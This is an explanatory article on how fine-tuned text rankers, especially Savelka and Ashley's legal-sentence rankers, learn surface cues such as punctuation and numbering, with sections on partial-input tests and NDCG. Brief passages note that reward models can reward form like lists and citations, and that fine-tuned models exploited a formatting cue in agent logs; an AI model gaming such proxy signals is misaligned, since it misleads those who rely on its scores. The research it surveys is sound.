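# How Fine-Tuned Text Rankers Learn to Judge Sentences by Form Rather Than Content

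## Text rankers, surface cues and shortcuts

A text ranker is a language model that scores texts so they can be sorted from most to least useful. Search engines use rankers to order web pages, and legal databases can use them to order passages from court decisions. AI companies use a similar model, called a reward model, to score a chatbot's answers while training it. Developers make most rankers by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model that has already learned the general patterns of a language and training it further on examples that people have labelled for a specific task.

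A label marks a text as useful without giving the reason. Texts labelled useful may share features of form, such as their length, their punctuation or the absence of list numbering, and a ranker that responds to those features can score well without judging a text's content. Savelka and Ashley (2021) found a clear case of this in *Discovering Explanatory Sentences in Legal Case Decisions Using Pre-trained Language Models*. One of their rankers received single sentences from US court decisions, without the legal concept that the sentences might explain, and still ordered them better than a standard keyword search.

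### From a language model to a ranker

The method goes back to BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018. During pre-training, BERT learns to predict randomly hidden words in a large body of ordinary text from the words on either side, which requires no human labels. A few months later, Nogueira and Cho (2019) turned this general model into a ranker in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*.

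They joined a query and one candidate passage into a single sequence of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a special marker at the front. BERT converts every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. One small added layer then converts the vector of the front marker into a probability *s* that the passage is relevant to the query. Training adjusts the whole model so as to lower this quantity, the loss:

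L = − Σ log(s) over relevant passages − Σ log(1 − s) over non-relevant passages

A relevant passage adds about 0.11 to the loss if it scores 0.9 and about 2.30 if it scores 0.1, so training pushes the scores of relevant passages towards 1 and the scores of other passages towards 0. For each new query, a fast keyword method collects candidates (a thousand in this case), the ranker scores each one separately, and the system sorts them by score.

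Nogueira and Cho tested the ranker on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. They scored each query as one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none appeared in the top ten, and averaged the scores over all queries. On a scale of 0 to 100, the larger version of BERT scored 36.5, more than double the 16.7 of the keyword formula BM25. The ranker needed only 100,000 training pairs, less than 0.3% of the data, to beat the best earlier system.

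*Teaching Nemotron Greek*, a 2026 project on search in modern Greek, measured what fine-tuning adds to a ranker. An off-the-shelf ranker did not measurably change the quality of the first search stage's ordering (a difference of −0.006 over 750 queries), while a fine-tuned model with the same architecture improved it by 0.047. On a larger evaluation, the fine-tuned model's lead over the off-the-shelf one shrank from 0.053 to 0.029, and the team withdrew its statement that a ranker without fine-tuning contributes nothing.

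Rankers can be trained on one passage at a time ("pointwise"), on a relevant passage contrasted with a non-relevant one, or on a whole list of candidates. *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking* (Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods, and contrasting two passages gave the best rankings at the largest model size. In all three, the loss depends only on scores and labels, so if two properties of a text predict the labels equally well, the loss does not favour the one the annotators had in mind.

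Large language models that receive only a written instruction now lead many ranking benchmarks. However, *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned rankers remain the standard in production because they are cheaper and faster.

### Cross-encoders, bi-encoders and reward models

Nogueira and Cho's ranker is a cross-encoder, a model that takes the query and the candidate text together and outputs one score. Every word of the query can affect how the model represents every word of the text, which makes for accurate rankings but requires a full run of the model for each pair. This architecture gives the model access to the query but doesn't ensure that the score depends on it much.

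A bi-encoder turns the query and the text into separate vectors and scores the pair by how similar the vectors are. A search engine can compute the vectors of all its texts in advance, so it can search millions of them quickly. But each text has the same vector for every query, so anything in that vector that marks it as a generally useful kind of text affects all searches alike. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, warn that a bi-encoder may associate relevance with "surface properties of documents, such as topic, style, or format".

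In a reward model, a chatbot's prompt takes the place of the query and a possible answer takes the place of the candidate text. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another AI system preferred. As *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets out, developers commonly assume that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

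P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A one-point lead gives a probability of 0.73, and equal scores give 0.5. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would not change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to that prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Like a search ranker, a reward model can pick up cues of form, such as lists and citations.

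### Measuring a ranking

Researchers evaluate a ranking by comparing it with the order that the human labels imply. The usual measure is NDCG@k (normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top *k* results). It suits labels with several grades, such as the four that Savelka and Ashley used to rate sentences, from 0 (no value) to 3 (high value).

The calculation goes down the list from the top. At each rank *i* it divides the label value by log₂(i + 1), so that a good text counts for less the lower it stands, and adds up the results:

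DCG@k = Σ label(i) / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to k

It then divides this sum by the sum for the best possible order, which makes 1 the top mark.

A ranker puts three sentences in an order with the labels 3, 0, 2. Dividing each label by the divisor for its rank (1, 1.585 and 2) and adding the results gives 3 + 0 + 1 = 4.00. The ideal order is 3, 2, 0, which gives 3 + 1.26 + 0 = 4.26. NDCG@3 is 4.00 divided by 4.26, or 0.94.

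The worst possible order of the same sentences (0, 2, 3) still scores 0.65, so a seemingly high NDCG may be no better than chance. It needs to be compared with the score of a random ordering. The score also depends on which version of the formula is used. In their survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) replace the label value with 2 to the power of the label, minus 1, so that a label of 3 counts as 7 and a label of 2 as 3. The example would then score 0.96. Savelka and Ashley used the plain label values, as do Ebrahimi and colleagues.

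NDCG depends only on the order of the labels, so two rankers that produce the same order get the same score, even if one responds to meaning and the other to punctuation.

### What makes a cue a shortcut

A surface cue is a property of a text's form, such as numbering, quotation marks, citations, length, complicated syntax or an unfinished sentence. Whether a ranker is wrong to respond to a cue depends on the task.

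"Shortcut" does imply a fault. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its current sense. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than chance, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes.

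At least three rules would have solved the original task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on data from the same source as the training set can't show which rule a model learned. It can expose overfitting, where a model succeeds on its training examples and fails on new ones of the same sort, but a shortcut by definition works on both. A tester can find a shortcut only with examples in which the cue and the intended property predict different labels.

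Geirhos and colleagues also report a case in language. BERT performed above chance at picking the correct line of argument by detecting the word "not". It had seemed to reason, but its performance fell to chance on a version of the dataset without such cues.

A ranker can fail on new material for reasons other than a shortcut. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested monoT5, a ranker fine-tuned on MS MARCO. On MS MARCO queries it scored an NDCG@10 of 0.722, compared with 0.497 for BM25 keyword ranking. On biology questions that require several steps of reasoning, it scored 0.102 and BM25 scored 0.181. Reliance on cues peculiar to MS MARCO might explain part of the drop, but so might the difficulty of the questions or the ranker's 512-token limit, since the benchmark has some very long passages.

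The definition also depends partly on human judgement, because which rule counts as the intended one is, in Geirhos and colleagues' phrase, "in the eye of the beholder". Nobody disagrees about the intended rule for stars and moons, but people may disagree about it for sentences that explain a legal concept.

### Three reasons why quotation marks can predict a label

Suppose a ranker gives higher scores to texts with quotation marks, and such texts also had better labels in its training data. Three quite different situations fit this description.

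Quotation marks may be part of what the user wants. A journalist searching for a minister's exact words needs direct quotation, and a ranker that ignored quotation marks would serve them badly. But the marks don't always indicate a quotation, since writers also put them around words used ironically. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish how likely the correct label is to change if the feature is changed (its probability of necessity) from how likely adding the feature is to produce the label in a text that lacked both (its probability of sufficiency). Their example is the word "not" in a sentence that contradicts another, which is often necessary but seldom sufficient. Even an ideal reader has to use such a feature, and a model goes wrong only when it uses the feature without the words around it.

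Quotation marks may also be a reliable sign of what the user wants, because judges who discuss the meaning of a term tend to put it in quotation marks. When Savelka and Ashley gave a ranker both the legal concept and the sentence, it tended to rank sentences highly if they had the concept in quotation marks. One of these sentences explains what people generally understand by a "switchblade knife". It would explain the term just as well without the marks, but they are a good sign of its value. Savelka and Ashley call relying on the marks "a viable strategy". But the same ranker also gave a high rank to a sentence that puts "wire communication" in quotation marks and defines it, though the sentence merely repeats the statute and the annotators had given it no value.

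The third possibility is an accident of the dataset. For example, annotators might label sentences from two databases, one of which puts quotation marks around every sentence it exports. If that database happens to hold most of the useful sentences, quotation marks will predict the label very well in this dataset but have no connection with usefulness elsewhere.

Valentini and colleagues deliberately made a surface cue correlate with relevance in one version of their training data. They put the string "[X]" in front of 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the others, then fine-tuned two small bi-encoders on this data. In the test data, only half of the relevant documents carried the string, so it was useless as a clue. The fine-tuned models still had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked it. BM25, which doesn't learn from labels, showed no such effect.

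Two checks distinguish the three situations. The first is whether deleting the quotation marks can change the correct label, which happens only when the marks are part of what the user wants, rather than a stand-in or an accident. The second is whether the marks still predict the label in a new collection, where a good stand-in keeps most of its predictive power and an accident loses it.

The stand-in is the disputed case. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other, and by that strict definition the judges' quotation marks are spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that such a correlation can still be stable and useful. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tides fairly well without causing them. In the papers they reviewed,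 they found four objections to correlations: the correlation is irrelevant to the task, it won't hold on new data, a person wouldn't use it, or it does harm. The first objection applies to quotation marks around a legal term, if relevance is understood strictly. The second and third probably don't, because courts share habits of punctuation and a lawyer skimming for definitions might look for the same marks.

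Much then depends on where the ranker will be used. Valentini and colleagues likewise hold that a built-in preference for certain documents is "not inherently problematic" in a ranker made for one collection, and they see the danger in rankers that have to serve any collection. A rule that favours quoted terms may serve a lawyer well in one set of decisions but would be a shortcut in a set where most quoted definitions only copy the statute.

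## A legal ranker that sees only the sentence

Legislators often use vague terms because a statute has to cover situations nobody has met yet. One US provision defines an "enterprise" as related activities performed for a "common business purpose". Whether two restaurants in the same city with the same owner count as one enterprise may depend on what that phrase means. A lawyer would look for the answer in earlier court decisions, but many sentences there that mention the phrase don't help. Savelka and Ashley quote one that only names "common business purpose" as the third test. Another of their examples is far more useful because it states that courts don't accept a joint profit motive as sufficient. Savelka and Ashley wanted a ranker that puts the useful sentences at the top.

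### How the sentences got their labels

Savelka and Ashley took their sentences from the Caselaw Access Project, a collection of more than 6.7 million US court decisions. They split the decisions into about 800 million sentences and searched them for 42 legal concepts from the US Code, the official collection of federal statutes. The concepts, such as "electronic signature" and "audiovisual work," span 20 areas of regulation. The searches produced 26,959 sentences.

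Eleven law students then sorted the sentences into four categories:

| Label | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High value | 3 | The sentence aims to elaborate on the meaning of the concept |
| Certain value | 2 | The sentence gives grounds for some conclusion about the meaning |
| Potential value | 1 | The sentence adds information to the source provision |
| No value | 0 | The sentence adds nothing to the source provision |

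The source provision is the passage of written law that contains the concept. A sentence that only repeats the statute, like the one that defines "wire communication", therefore has no value, and neither does one that uses the term in a completely different sense. So in principle, labeling a sentence reliably requires knowing both the concept and the provision.

"No value" and "potential value" are by far the most common labels, and one of them is the largest category for almost every concept. Good explanations are rare, so a ranker would save a lawyer time.

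Two annotators with law degrees went over the labels in a second pass. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.79. This measure compares how much annotators disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement, so the two annotators disagreed roughly one-fifth as much as expected by chance. That is good agreement for a difficult legal judgement, but some labels are still open to dispute.

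### Three rankers with different inputs

Savelka and Ashley made the three rankers by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base separately for each of three inputs. RoBERTa-base is a version of BERT with an improved pre-training procedure and 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They chose it over the 355-million-parameter version so they could run experiments faster.

The sentence-only ranker received only the candidate sentence. The concept-and-sentence ranker also received the legal concept. The provision-and-sentence ranker received the sentence and the full source provision, but no indication of which term in the provision needed explaining. No ranker received all three inputs.

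The sentence-only ranker had some access to the concept, because the search retrieved only sentences that mention it. But the input did not mark which words named the concept. If a sentence mentioned both "motion pictures" and "audiovisual works", the ranker could not determine which of the two a lawyer was asking about.

Each ranker was trained as a classifier. For every sentence it produced four probabilities, one per label, which add up to 1. Savelka and Ashley turned these into a single score by weighting each probability with the points for its label:

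score = 0 × P(no value) + 1 × P(potential value) + 2 × P(certain value) + 3 × P(high value)

The score is the expected value of the label, so probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0. Sorting by the most probable label alone would have left large groups of sentences tied and ignored the classifier's confidence. But the expected value also loses some information. Probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 also give 2.0, although they put 90% on "certain value", while the most probable label in the first example is "high value", at 40%.

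Savelka and Ashley divided the 42 concepts into six groups of seven, called folds. In each of six rounds, they trained a ranker on four folds, used another to choose the best of ten saved versions, and tested that version on the remaining fold. They used a different test fold each round, so every concept was used for testing once.

The researchers split the data by concept, so a ranker never trained on sentences retrieved for the concepts it was tested on. A rule such as "sentences about switchblade knives tend to be useful" would not have helped with "electronic signature". What the sentence-only ranker learned had to carry over to new concepts, which favours general properties of a sentence over the vocabulary of one topic. But the training and test sentences came from the same collection of decisions and the same annotation project, so the results don't show whether what the ranker learned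 applies to judges' writing in general or only to this dataset.

### How the rankers scored

The table gives NDCG@10 and NDCG@100, in that order. Savelka and Ashley included the top 100 because a lawyer who trusts a search will read much further down the list than most web users. They called a concept "large" if it had more than 550 sentences and "dense" if valuable sentences were common among them.

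| Method | Small sparse (12 concepts) | Small dense (18) | Large sparse (6) | Large dense (6) | All 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .38 / .67 | .52 / .76 | .25 / .29 | .47 / .48 | .43 / .63 |
| BM25 with context | .48 / .76 | .59 / .80 | .49 / .42 | .63 / .55 | .55 / .70 |
| Sentence-only | .50 / .71 | .61 / .80 | .46 / .47 | .83 / .77 | .59 / .72 |
| Concept-and-sentence | .59 / .76 | .72 / .85 | .64 / .50 | .86 / .77 | .69 / .77 |
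| Provision-and-sentence | .57 / .80 | .74 / .87 | .73 / .59 | .89 / .80 | .71 / .80 |

To decide whether a concept was dense, they gave each of its sentences 10 points for high value, 5 for certain value, 1 for potential value or 0 for no value, and took the average. The cut-off was 2.0, so a concept with 10% high-value, 10% certain-value and 40% potential-value sentences would average 1.9 and count as sparse.

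A random order scores as high as 0.76 for small dense concepts. When a concept has few sentences, the top 100 includes much of the list in any order, and when many of those sentences are valuable, some land near the top by chance. For large sparse concepts, a random order scores only 0.29 over the top 100.

"BM25 with context" combines a keyword score for the sentence with a keyword score for the whole court decision. Overall, the sentence-only ranker beat it by 0.04 at 10 and 0.02 at 100. BM25 doesn't measure content either. It gives high scores to sentences that repeat the concept, and because Savelka and Ashley had set it not to penalise length, it often ranked very long sentences highly. An earlier system of theirs, built on 161 hand-made features, scored 0.65 at 10 and 0.77 at 100, well above the sentence-only ranker.

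The sentence-only ranker's lead also depends heavily on the six large dense concepts, where it scored 0.83 at 10 and 0.77 at 100, against 0.63 and 0.55 for BM25 with context. For small sparse concepts, it was slightly ahead at 10 but behind at 100, with 0.71 against 0.76. Without the six large dense concepts, the two methods have almost equal averages, about 0.55 and 0.54 at 10 and about 0.72 each at 100.

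One plausible reason is that a long list with many valuable sentences contains plenty that are obviously useful even when read alone. A ranker can fill the top of the list with those and avoid the harder cases. Where valuable sentences are rare, sentences that only look useful take up more of the top places. Six concepts are too few to establish this, and the scores within each group vary widely.

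Savelka and Ashley also tested whether each ranker's overall lead at 100 over the random and keyword baselines could be due to chance. The p-value, which is the probability of differences at least this large if the methods were equally good, was 0.0002 for the provision-and-sentence ranker, 0.012 for the concept-and-sentence ranker and 0.022 for the sentence-only ranker. The tests didn't compare the rankers with each other, so they don't establish that adding the concept or the provision improved the ranking.

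However, a later experiment points to the same conclusion. In *Prompting Beats Fine-Tuning*, Wang and Savelka (2026) used ModernBERT, a newer model, and obtained NDCG scores of 0.58 and 0.72 from the sentence alone and 0.66 and 0.77 with the provision. They used the version of NDCG that gives extra weight to high labels.

### Where partial-input tests come from

Savelka and Ashley presented the sentence-only ranker as one of three approaches to the task and took its result as evidence that sentences carry "some signal" about their own usefulness. The experiment can also serve as a partial-input test, in which researchers train a model without information the task requires and see how well it does.

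Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The tester chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model on the reduced training examples, and tests it on the reduced test examples. If the new model does well, the full dataset can be partly solved without the missing part.

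The best-known tests of this kind concern natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to decide, because a hypothesis such as "the woman is asleep" can contradict one premise and follow from another.

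In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large inference dataset, it chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied kinds of text, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

The way the datasets were made explains much of this. Crowd workers received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label, and they used similar strategies. For a contradiction, many wrote a sentence with "nobody" or "no". For an entailment, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Length was also informative, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words or punctuation marks were neutral.

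Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, a model that received only the hypotheses did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. On one, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models with the full input was 80.6%.

They also grouped the datasets by how people had made them. In "elicited" datasets such as SNLI, people wrote a hypothesis to fit a label, while in "judged" datasets, people only labelled existing sentence pairs. Compared with always choosing the most common label, the hypothesis-only model improved accuracy most on the two elicited datasets, doubling it on SNLI and raising it by more than half on MultiNLI. It did no better than that baseline on three of the five judged datasets, and raised accuracy by only about a tenth on the other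 two.

The legal sentences belong with the judged data because judges wrote them to decide cases, long before any law student labeled them. Nobody could have shaped a sentence to fit its label, so the habits of crowd workers can't explain the sentence-only ranker's success. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data written by language models rather than crowd workers.

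Ranking also differs from inference in that some texts are useless whatever the query, while a hypothesis has no correct label until someone supplies a premise. A bare section heading, for example, explains no legal concept. *Neural Passage Quality Estimation for Static Pruning* (2024) compares methods that score passages without any query, so that a search engine can drop the worst ones and save space. A neural model trained for this purpose was much better than the other methods at finding passages that answered no known query. A good score on partial input is therefore less alarming in a ranker than in an inference model, because part of the signal may be legitimate.

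### How much of the score comes from the sentence alone

A rough way to express the result is to ask how much of the best ranker's improvement over random order the sentence-only ranker also achieved. At 10 this gives:

(0.59 − 0.43) / (0.71 − 0.43) = 0.16 / 0.28 = 57%

At 100 the share is 0.09 / 0.17, or 53%, but it is 91% for large dense concepts and 31% for small sparse ones. So for a concept with a long list and many good sentences, a ranker could get most of the available score without any information about which concept the user had in mind.

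These percentages are rough. Because the published scores are rounded to two decimals, the overall figure at 100 could be anywhere between 47% and 59%. Later models have also scored higher than the provision-and-sentence ranker on the same data, and using a higher top score would make the share smaller. Finally, equal gains in NDCG may not be equally helpful to a lawyer.

A more basic problem is that two models can earn similar scores on different examples. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied datasets in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's work and has to name the step that caused a failure. On one dataset, a simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time was right on 82 of 163 failures. GPT-4.1, a large language model that could compare each step with the earlier ones, was also right on 82, but only 36 of these were the same failures.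 The provision-and-sentence ranker may likewise owe some of its score to sentences that the sentence-only ranker misplaced, and it may have misplaced others that the sentence-only ranker got right. The scores therefore don't show that 57% of its improvement came from the sentence.

By the same calculation, BM25 with context, which counts words in the sentence and the decision, achieved 43% of the best ranker's improvement at 10. This figure shouldn't be added to the sentence-only ranker's 57% to account for the whole improvement, because the two methods may well favour some of the same sentences.

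The sentence-only result also doesn't separate the effect of form from that of content. The ranker received every word of the sentence, so it could have recognised a definition by its punctuation, by a word such as "means", or by some grasp of what the sentence explains. Isolating form would require removing more of the input, for instance by training a classifier on length, numbering and punctuation alone. Savelka and Ashley reported no such classifier, and their evidence for particular cues comes from reading individual sentences in the rankings.

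Xu and Gao did restrict the input that far. In one set of 311 agent logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in all but one case, a side effect of how the dataset's makers had inserted the errors. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning used only this formal cue, ignoring what the text said, and was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, given the full logs, was right 58.8% of the time.

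### A weak score does not clear a dataset

A dataset can be flawed even when a partial-input model does badly on it. Feng and colleagues built two versions of SNLI to show how this can happen.

In one version, every hypothesis appeared three times, once with each label, and the label's name replaced the premise. A model given only the hypothesis could do no better than chance, because each hypothesis had all three labels, but a model given the full input could get every answer right by reading the label in the premise.

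Training a model on premises alone would expose that trick, so in the other version they split the clue between a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Code word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis had B, contradiction if it had F, and neutral if it had D. With C in the premise, B meant contradiction. Neither code word revealed the label by itself, so both partial-input tests would miss the clue, but the two together made the task trivial.

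Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in SNLI, a real dataset. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis was 70.1% accurate. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. In one of the examples this corrected, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was about a crying boy. A person could infer almost nothing from that word, but children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras, so the classifier correctly answered "contradiction".

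They illustrate the practical consequences with SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset. Its makers selected wrong answers that would fool simple classifiers, including partial-input ones. BERT, a much stronger model that had the full input, solved it easily.

The sentence-only ranker did only slightly better than random order on small sparse concepts (0.71 at 100, against 0.67), but those concepts may still have shortcuts that depend on comparing two texts. For example, a ranker that also receives the provision might score a sentence by how many words the two share, without working out whether the sentence adds anything. A sentence-only ranker can't learn that rule, so testing one can't reveal it.

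### A strong score does not show that a full-input model ignores the rest

The opposite mistake is to assume that if a model can do well on part of the input, a model given all of it must be using only that part. Gururangan and colleagues came close to this when they concluded that full-input models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. They divided the SNLI test examples into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models got 93.4% of the easy examples right and 72.7% of the hard ones. But 72.7% is about twice what guessing would achieve, on examples where cues in the hypothesis had misled the classifier.

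Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare partial-input training to a person learning a task from examples with half of each removed. The learner has to rely on whatever clues are left, but might do the task properly if given complete examples. A partial-input test trains a separate model on the incomplete examples, so its results don't show what another model learned from complete ones.

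To find out, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the model that Savelka and Ashley used, on full inference examples. They then took test examples that a partial-input or simple word-counting model got right, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis described a girl riding her ox in a desert. It was false under the original premise, in which she was walking the ox through a green field, and became true when the премise was rewritten to have her riding it across the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

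On the 300 edited SNLI examples, the full-input model was right between 76% and 90% of the time for five of the six label changes, but only 42% of the time for the change from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger overlook this exception when they describe the results as consistently above 70%. The model clearly used the premise, but its accuracy was below the 91% it achieved on ordinary test examples, so cues in the hypothesis may still have influenced it. Srikanth and Rudinger's description of partial-input results as "agnostic warning signs" is fair.

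Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, developed a test that doesn't require rewriting any text. When a model had predicted some relation between two texts, they replaced one with a random text from the same dataset and checked whether the prediction changed. It should nearly always change, because a random text is rarely related to the one it is paired with.

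Results depended on the dataset. Models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their predictions in only 47% to 82% of cases, so they often gave the same answer without the premise that was supposed to justify it. Models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, changed their predictions in at least 97% of cases, even though models given only part of the input had also done well on that dataset. A high partial-input score was therefore a poor predictor of how full-input models behaved.

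Elazar and colleagues also explain why it isn't enough to delete part of a trained model's input and see whether its answer stays the same. The model wasn't trained on incomplete examples, so it may behave oddly for that reason alone. Replacing a text with another real text keeps the input in the form the model was trained on.

Fine-tuned models can, however, depend on a cue almost completely. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models on the agent logs in which reasoning stopped after the error, and the models then identified the right step at least 99.7% of the time. When the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. With the same added text, accuracy fell by only 4.5 points for one of the models before fine-tuning, and by at most 9 points for two large models without fine-tuning. The partial-input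 test had established that the cue existed, but the researchers had to change the cue to find out which models used it.

The sentence-only ranker must have relied on the sentence, because it saw nothing else. In the 2021 results, the other two legal rankers scored 0.10 and 0.12 higher at 10, which suggests that they made some use of the concept or the provision. For large dense concepts, however, the concept-and-sentence ranker scored 0.77 at 100, the same as the sentence-only ranker. It may have largely ignored the concept there, or it may have used the concept, with gains on some sentences offsetting losses on others.

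A swap test could help decide between these explanations. For example, a tester could pair a sentence about switchblade knives with the concept "electronic signature" and see whether the concept-and-sentence ranker's score falls. Savelka and Ashley did not report such a test. Even a large fall could also come from a ranker that only looked for the words "electronic signature" in the sentence. Elazar and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their own test, which a model can pass by checking whether the two texts share words.

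## What individual sentences revealed about the ranker

To find out which properties of a sentence their rankers responded to, Savelka and Ashley examined sentences ranked high or low and compared these rankings with the annotators' labels. They describe several cues, each with at least one example.

### Headings, fragments and quoted statutes

The sentence-only ranker put very short sentence fragments at the bottom of its lists, such as "Communication & Navigation Equipment" and "B. Non-Disclosure of PreExisting Works", both labeled "no value". They look like section headings that the sentence-splitting software kept as separate items. A heading alone explains nothing, so ranking such fragments last works for almost any legal concept, and a careful human reader would do the same.

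The ranker also tended to give low scores to sentences with numbering, references, complicated structure, or an abrupt start or end. Savelka and Ashley think these features allowed it to recognise quotations from written law. Their example, labelled "no value", begins "Derives independent economic value, actual or potential, from not being generally known" and ends with "[f] (2)". It has no subject, and the numbering at the end seems to belong to the next item in a list.

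When a sentence quotes a statute, the sentence-only ranker can't distinguish the source provision from any other, but a low score is usually right in both cases. A sentence that only quotes the source provision has no value, and one that quotes another provision is less useful because that provision may well use the term in a different sense.

### Sentences that state what something is

Sentences that describe one thing as another tended to get high scores. One such sentence, labeled "high value", begins "Screen output is considered an audiovisual work". A lawyer can learn from it that a particular thing falls under the concept, which is one of the kinds of explanation Savelka and Ashley were looking for.

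"Avionics are aircraft radios and navigation equipment" has a similar form but is labeled only "potential value". The source provision concerns equipment on ships, but this sentence is about aircraft.

Adding the concept to the input wouldn't solve this problem, since the words "navigation equipment" are the same in both senses. Adding the source provision could help in principle, but the provision-and-sentence ranker did badly on three large sparse concepts that had many sentences using the term in another sense. It had learned to give low ranks to sentences that repeat the statute, but not to sentences that use the term in another sense. Savelka and Ashley suggest that the dataset may have been too small for the ranker to learn this.

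### How the rule for quoted statutes failed on "aural transfer"

A sentence may also quote a different provision that defines the concept the lawyer is asking about. Savelka and Ashley's defence of the rule doesn't cover this case, which is rare because few of their concepts have a legal definition. One that does is "aural transfer", a term in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act.

In one sentence, a court cites the Act with its public law number, a section number, volume and page references, and a code citation, then quotes the definition as "a transfer containing the human voice" at any point between origin and reception. The annotators labeled the sentence "high value" because it tells a lawyer directly what the term means. But it has the references, numbering and complicated structure of sentences the ranker usually puts near the bottom.

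On this concept, the sentence-only ranker had an NDCG@100 of 0.53, while random order averaged 0.62. A ranker that had learned nothing relevant would score about the same as random order, so the lower score suggests that this one sorted sentences by a property that was negatively correlated with their value. For example, suppose two sentences in a list of six quote the definition (3 points each) and the other four are worth 0 points. Random orders average 0.68. A ranker that puts both quotations last scores 0.46, and reversing its list would raise the score to 1.

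This is the paper's best evidence for a particular cue, because the rule implies that the ranker should do badly on a concept whose best sentences quote a statute, and it did. But chance could produce the same result, since one random order in fifteen puts both quotations last in the six-sentence example. "Aural transfer" is also only one of 42 concepts, and Savelka and Ashley don't report how the other two rankers did on it, so it may have been hard for all three.

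The no-value sentence that defines "wire communication" also introduces a term in quotation marks and then quotes a definition from written law, so no rule about form could reliably separate the two sentences. A ranker would have to compare each quotation with the source provision, and only the provision-and-sentence ranker of the three could do that. Savelka and Ashley found that this ranker recognised sentences with no value very accurately.

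### Cues that require the concept

The concept-and-sentence ranker could learn everything the sentence-only ranker could, as well as cues that involve the concept. The clearest of these cues was quotation marks around the concept, which the ranker favored, as in the sentence about a "switchblade knife". In another example, a court describes a subsection "entitled 'Navigation Equipment'" that requires tankers to carry GPS receivers and two radar systems. The ranker correctly placed this sentence high, since its label is "high value". But the quotation marks only set off a title, and the sentence is useful because it lists the equipment.

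This ranker also gave high ranks to three high-value sentences that the sentence-only ranker had missed. In one, a court holds that certain duty titles "do not qualify as identifying particulars". Another says that airplanes' need for wings does not mean that "all wing designs have independent economic value". The third states that motion pictures are audiovisual works of a certain kind. Savelka and Ashley rewrote such sentences as patterns, such as a noun phrase followed by "have" and the concept, or "qualify" followed by a noun phrase and the concept.

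These patterns are closer to content than quotation marks are. When a court decides whether something is an instance of a concept, it explains where the concept's limits lie, and a negative answer can be as useful as a positive one. The patterns could still mislead, for example if the sentence only reports what one party argued or uses the term in another sense.

Quotation seems to lower a sentence's score in one ranker and raise it in the other. Both rankers learned from the same sentences and labels, but only one received the concept. Without the concept, a ranker can't determine whether the words in quotation marks are the term the lawyer needs explained, a passage of statute, or a witness's remark.

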